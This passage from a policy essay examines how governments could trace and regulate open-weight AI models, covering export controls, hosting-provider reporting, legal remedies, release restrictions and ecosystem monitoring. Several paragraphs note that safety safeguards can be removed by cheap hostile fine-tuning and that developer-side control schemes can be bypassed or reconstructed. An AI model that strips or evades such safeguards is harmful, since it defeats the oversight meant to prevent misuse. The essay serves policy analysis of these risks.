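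Congress has considered giving the president more power over model exports. Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs* describes a bill on exports to foreign adversaries. The bill cleared the committee with strong bipartisan support in 2024 but did not become law. A control on open weights would have to stop developers from publishing them, because a public download page serves every country. That would raise a free-speech question. In the 1990s, American courts in some cases treated publishing encryption source code as protected speech, though weights differ from source code in that a training program produces them as numbers, rather than people writing them as text for others to read.

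China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreign access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, and future open-source exports would face simpler licensing. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

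Under these rules Beijing could learn what Moonshot or Alibaba plans to release, and perhaps delay it. It would learn much less about who uses the model afterwards. If Alibaba installed a restricted model for a foreign customer, it could name that customer in its application. Airbnb downloaded Qwen without any agreement with Alibaba, so Alibaba would have had no reason to mention Airbnb in an application to publish the weights.

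### Customer checks at cloud companies

Many people run open-weight models on rented cloud computers, and the cloud companies know who is paying. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. The proposal, which stalled, would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

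A newer American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). To know whether they need a licence, data centre operators have to find out who their large customers are, including those who rent through an intermediary. The rule could greatly affect developers. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule does not affect copies of Moonshot's Kimi models that people have already downloaded.

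Rules aimed at large-scale training also miss most people who adapt a released model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so one pass over our engineer's letters takes

6 × 8 billion weights × 20 million tokens ≈ 10¹⁸ operations.

A modern AI chip can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a server with eight of them would finish the job in about five minutes. That is too little computation to reach any reporting threshold designed for frontier models. The finished 4-bit model takes up only 4 gigabytes, so it can run on a good laptop instead of in a data centre.

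A cloud company that runs a model for its customers can tell whether they are using Larch or Qwen, but one that only rents out servers can't tell this from its bills. Airbnb runs its Chinese models through American service providers, so officials might be able to trace Airbnb's use of the models through those providers without testing its chatbot.

Requiring these hosts to report which customers use particular models could therefore cover many companies with few reports. Officials could check each report against the host's billing records, which the host also needs for its accounts and taxes, so a false report would be harder to hide than a false notice on a website. The requirement would also give customers who want privacy a reason to rent bare servers or buy their own.

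Finding out what customers use a model for would be much more intrusive, because someone would have to read their prompts. American law restricts when hosting companies may give the government the contents of customers' communications, and investigators usually need a warrant or another legal order. They could get one for a suspected hacker's logs, if the host had kept them, but not to search every customer's conversations for uses worth investigating.

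## What a regulator can do once a use has been traced

Knowing that ClaimDesk 2 descends from Larch is useful only if somebody can act on it. Some actions need more evidence than others. Northfield would need only to suspect that a firm uses Larch to warn it about a flaw in the model, while a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular person did.

### What each remedy requires

The table lists seven possible responses and what the authorities or the developer would need to know for each. The standards of proof come from US law.

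| Remedy | Base model | Operator | Purpose | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a flaw | Needed | Only for a direct warning | Not needed | No legal standard |
| Procurement ban | Needed | Known from the bid | Only if the ban covers certain functions | The buyer can make the supplier prove its case |
| Licence claim | Needed | Needed | Only if the licence bans certain uses | More likely than not |
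| Export sanctions | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts |
| Liability for harm | Only to sue the developer | Needed | Less important than the cause of the harm | More likely than not |
| Criminal charge | Rarely needed | A named person or company | Usually needed, as proof of intent | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Decision on a future release | Needed | Not needed | Needed, as a general pattern | No fixed standard |

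A regulator can send warnings on weaker evidence than it needs for any other action. Suppose that checking a product for the flaw costs a firm $500, and that a firm using Larch loses $5,000 on average if it ignores the flaw. A warning is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the product descends from Larch exceeds 10%. In the market-wide screening described earlier, 48% of flagged products were real descendants, which is more than enough to justify warnings. It would not be enough for a lawsuit, because each flagged firm is slightly more likely to be innocent than not.

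A licence claim over a forbidden use, such as surveillance, depends on correctly identifying the base model, the operator and the purpose. If Northfield is 80% sure of each, and the three are independent, the chance that it is right about all of them is only 51% (0.8³). American courts usually ask whether each fact is more likely than not, without multiplying the probabilities, so Northfield might win with 60% on each, even though the chance of being right about all three is 22%. A regulator should use the combined probability when deciding which cases to pursue.

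Weak evidence can also help a claimant obtain stronger evidence. In an American civil case, a plausible complaint usually lets the claimant demand documents from the other side. Northfield could use a match from the chat window, together with a former employee's statement, to ask for ClaimDesk 2's weights under a confidentiality order. A comparison of the weights would then settle the question of descent.

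A government buyer has an easier task because the supplier wants the contract. Before signing, the buyer can require a bill of materials and an inspection of the weights, and it can buy elsewhere if the supplier refuses. The proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work could operate this way.

Sanctions depend on what an organisation does, regardless of which model it uses. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe the company threatens national security. Listing restricts what American firms may sell to the company. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is on the list. This limits its access to American chips, but it still releases weights, and people still download them.

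Someone harmed by a product often doesn't need to know its base model to sue the manufacturer. Under new European product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, a manufacturer is responsible for a defective product even if the defect came from free software inside it. Identifying the base model matters more if victims can also sue its developer. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) argues for a safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour protects those who meet certain conditions from liability, so tracing a model to a protected developer would not lead to damages from that developer.

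### Why the remedy has to reach a person or company

A hosted model can disappear quickly, as the American government's dispute with Anthropic showed in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. The government later reversed its decision.

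Anthropic could not have done this with published weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by about 100 experts, adds that there is no way to ensure that all copies of a released model receive safety updates. Northfield could publish a corrected Larch, but ClaimDesk 2 would keep the flaw until the firm that built it repeated its fine-tuning, merging and quantization on the new version. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Northfield could withdraw Larch, but it could not recall the copies that others had already downloaded.

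A remote off switch would not help, because users control the program that runs the weights and can remove any check from it. Casper and colleagues discuss designs that would keep some control with the developer. One keeps several of the model's layers on the developer's server, so the user's computer has to contact the server for each new token. This slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Another encrypts the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, though, and Larch has eight billion. A model released either way isn't truly open-weight, because only the developer can run it independently.

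A court can still order the firm behind ClaimDesk 2 to delete the model, and punish the firm if it disobeys. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. How well such an order works depends partly on the company's honesty about backups. The order may also have to allow time for a replacement, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take six months.

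These orders have little effect on a Chinese military laboratory or an unidentified hacker. In such cases, governments can turn to intermediaries within their reach, such as a hosting company, a reseller or a bank. A repository can delete a harmful derivative to prevent new downloads, but it has to find the model first. Casper and colleagues note that sites like Hugging Face struggle to identify models that violate their rules.

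### Restricting the release of the most capable weights

If a developer can't observe or stop misuse of released weights, or take the model back, its last chance to prevent harm is before release. This is the main argument for restricting the most capable models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2026) proposes a tiered system in which the openness of a release depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, even with safeguards.

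Safeguards are a weak substitute for control because users can train them away. Casper and colleagues found that when outside testers attacked the best protected models, the safeguards withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better in some fields. Several experiments greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons this way, though an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. A model without the knowledge can also still use a textbook that someone gives it.

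Recent hacking results make the argument more urgent. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open model able to build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which its own developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American developers compete with Zhipu and have an interest in such warnings, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology also judged the model the most capable open-weight system at hacking so far. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

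Opponents ask what a restriction would achieve if someone else publishes an equally capable model. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. The June order to Anthropic is a partial test. Lawfare reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day under the MIT licence and advertised it as free of border restrictions. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Such models take longer than that to train, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of the releases, but customers did have other models to use.

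This objection would be weaker if China restricted its own releases. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese approach in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. China's commerce ministry also talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access, possibly by banning public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. In its October 2026 commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS interpreted the draft export controls as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open weights. The draft treats open-source releases more lightly, which suggests selective restrictions rather than a general ban.

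Poor tracing is a stronger reason to restrict some models than others. The same people commit fraud or harassment repeatedly, so a good chance of identifying them would deter many and let the police stop the rest. Better tracing could therefore replace some restrictions. But after a single attack that kills thousands of people, identifying the base model would do little good. The case for withholding a model that could help with such an attack depends on how severe the harm would be and how much the model would contribute, so it would remain even if tracing were perfect.

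### Monitoring the ecosystem as a whole

Governments can also make policy without identifying individual users. If they know how capable open models are, roughly how widely people use them and which kinds of misuse are growing, they can tighten the rules when the evidence changes. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended this approach. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the NTIA found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor them and to act as they became more capable.

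The government followed the first part of this advice. Its January 2025 export rule exempted published weights, and *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reason, that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". The government has also made progress in measuring capabilities, as NIST's assessment of Zhipu's model shows. It has done less to measure use. In September 2026, more than two years after the NTIA's advice, the bill on measuring adoption was still before Congress. The government's capacity to act is weaker still. Cheung and Wang write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

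Monitoring public models is technically manageable. Hugging Face has 2.9 million repositories, and each modelDNA check takes about two minutes. Comparing them all with a list of known base models would take 11 years over one connection, but about 40 days over a hundred. Building a complete family tree is harder because it also requires comparing derivatives with each other, and developers add new models daily. Casper and colleagues consider such mapping desirable but impractical with current methods, and merged models remain a particular problem.

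Such a survey would still miss private models. Confidential reports from hosting companies could provide some of the information about real deployment that Meinhardt and colleagues call for. A regulator could then publish totals by industry without naming anyone.

A bigger weakness is that monitoring is slow. The House investigation took seven months and covered three companies, while the best open model was about three months behind the closed ones in December. A dangerous capability could therefore spread from closed to open models before a similar investigation finished. Monitoring is good enough for gradual problems, such as dependence on foreign suppliers, but too slow to be the only protection against a sudden one.

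### Added risk and control at the point of harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the deciding question is how much risk open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Researchers call this the marginal risk. To estimate it for phishing, for example, an analyst would:

1. Specify the threat, such as criminals using Larch to write fake messages from a bank.
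2. Estimate how much phishing would occur without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as email filters.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the damage despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily better defences could deal with the increase.
6. State the assumptions and remaining uncertainties.

Criminals wrote convincing phishing messages long before language models existed, and the recipient still has to open the message and follow the link. A better filter would stop these messages whether Larch, a closed model or a person wrote them. Restricting Larch would affect only the messages written with it, and might not stop even those if the criminals switched models.

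Controls at the point of harm have the advantage of not requiring attribution. A company that makes DNA can refuse a dangerous order whichever model helped to design it. America's Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim doesn't have to know which image generator made them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise points to the places where AI systems interact with the outside world, such as cloud services and identity checks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to act.

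There is less evidence that these defences will be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists many of them, including DNA screening, stronger login checks and offline backups, but finds little research on how well they work against AI-related threats. Funding is also small. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. Some uses also have no convenient point of control. If a government runs Larch on its own machines to watch its citizens, no outside company can refuse the transaction.

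Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total increase, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises. If each of twenty releases raises the yearly number of successful attacks by 2%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the number by 49% (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). An analyst can avoid this by also comparing each release with a fixed starting date. The estimate still requires knowing how often attackers use open models, which is hard to learn when tracing is poor.

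Some policies combine these approaches. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban but argues that developers of open models should be required to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This would change current practice substantially, since only gpt-oss, among the leading open models that Casper and colleagues examined, came with published tests of the effects of hostile fine-tuning. They also suggest releasing models in stages. Northfield could offer Larch as a hosted service for several months and watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. It would learn about uses that it could not observe after release, although criminals willing to wait would hold off until they could download the model.

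### What better tracing would cost

Many people choose open-weight models because nobody else can read their prompts. A hospital can summarise patient records without sending them to another company, and a journalist can search leaked documents without alerting anyone. Mandatory registration would leave the prompts private but create a list of users that a hostile government could demand or a hacker could steal. A Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, which would destroy the core of open access. Researchers also have reason to value anonymity because, as Casper and colleagues point out, some major developers use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder good-faith safety testing.

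The paperwork would burden small developers disproportionately. If keeping a bill of materials and answering regulators took half of one employee's time, it would use a tenth of the staff time at a five-person company but hardly affect Alibaba or Google. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems. A regulator could exempt small firms, but it would then have no records from many of the firms that adapt models.

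Disclosure can also bring trouble to companies that have broken no rule. DoorDash received a letter from Congress after a co-founder's public post. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed parts of the House report and found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken a law. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted industry experts who called the request to DoorDash politically motivated and warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that view, but other executives may still decide to say less about the models they use. Confidential reporting would give them less reason to hide this information, but would also keep it from the public and smaller buyers.

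Marks and registration rules may drive away the users whom investigators most want to find. Suppose 1,000 people run Larch and 50 of them are criminals. Northfield adds a mark to a new version, and 40 criminals and 50 honest users switch to an unmarked model. Northfield can then trace only the remaining 910 users, of whom 1.1% are criminals, down from 5%. International agreement on marking would limit this, but older unmarked weights would still be available. The House Homeland Security Committee and Hedlin both want the United States to produce better open models. Such models could draw ordinary businesses back to developers that American regulators can reach, but criminals would have no reason to switch.
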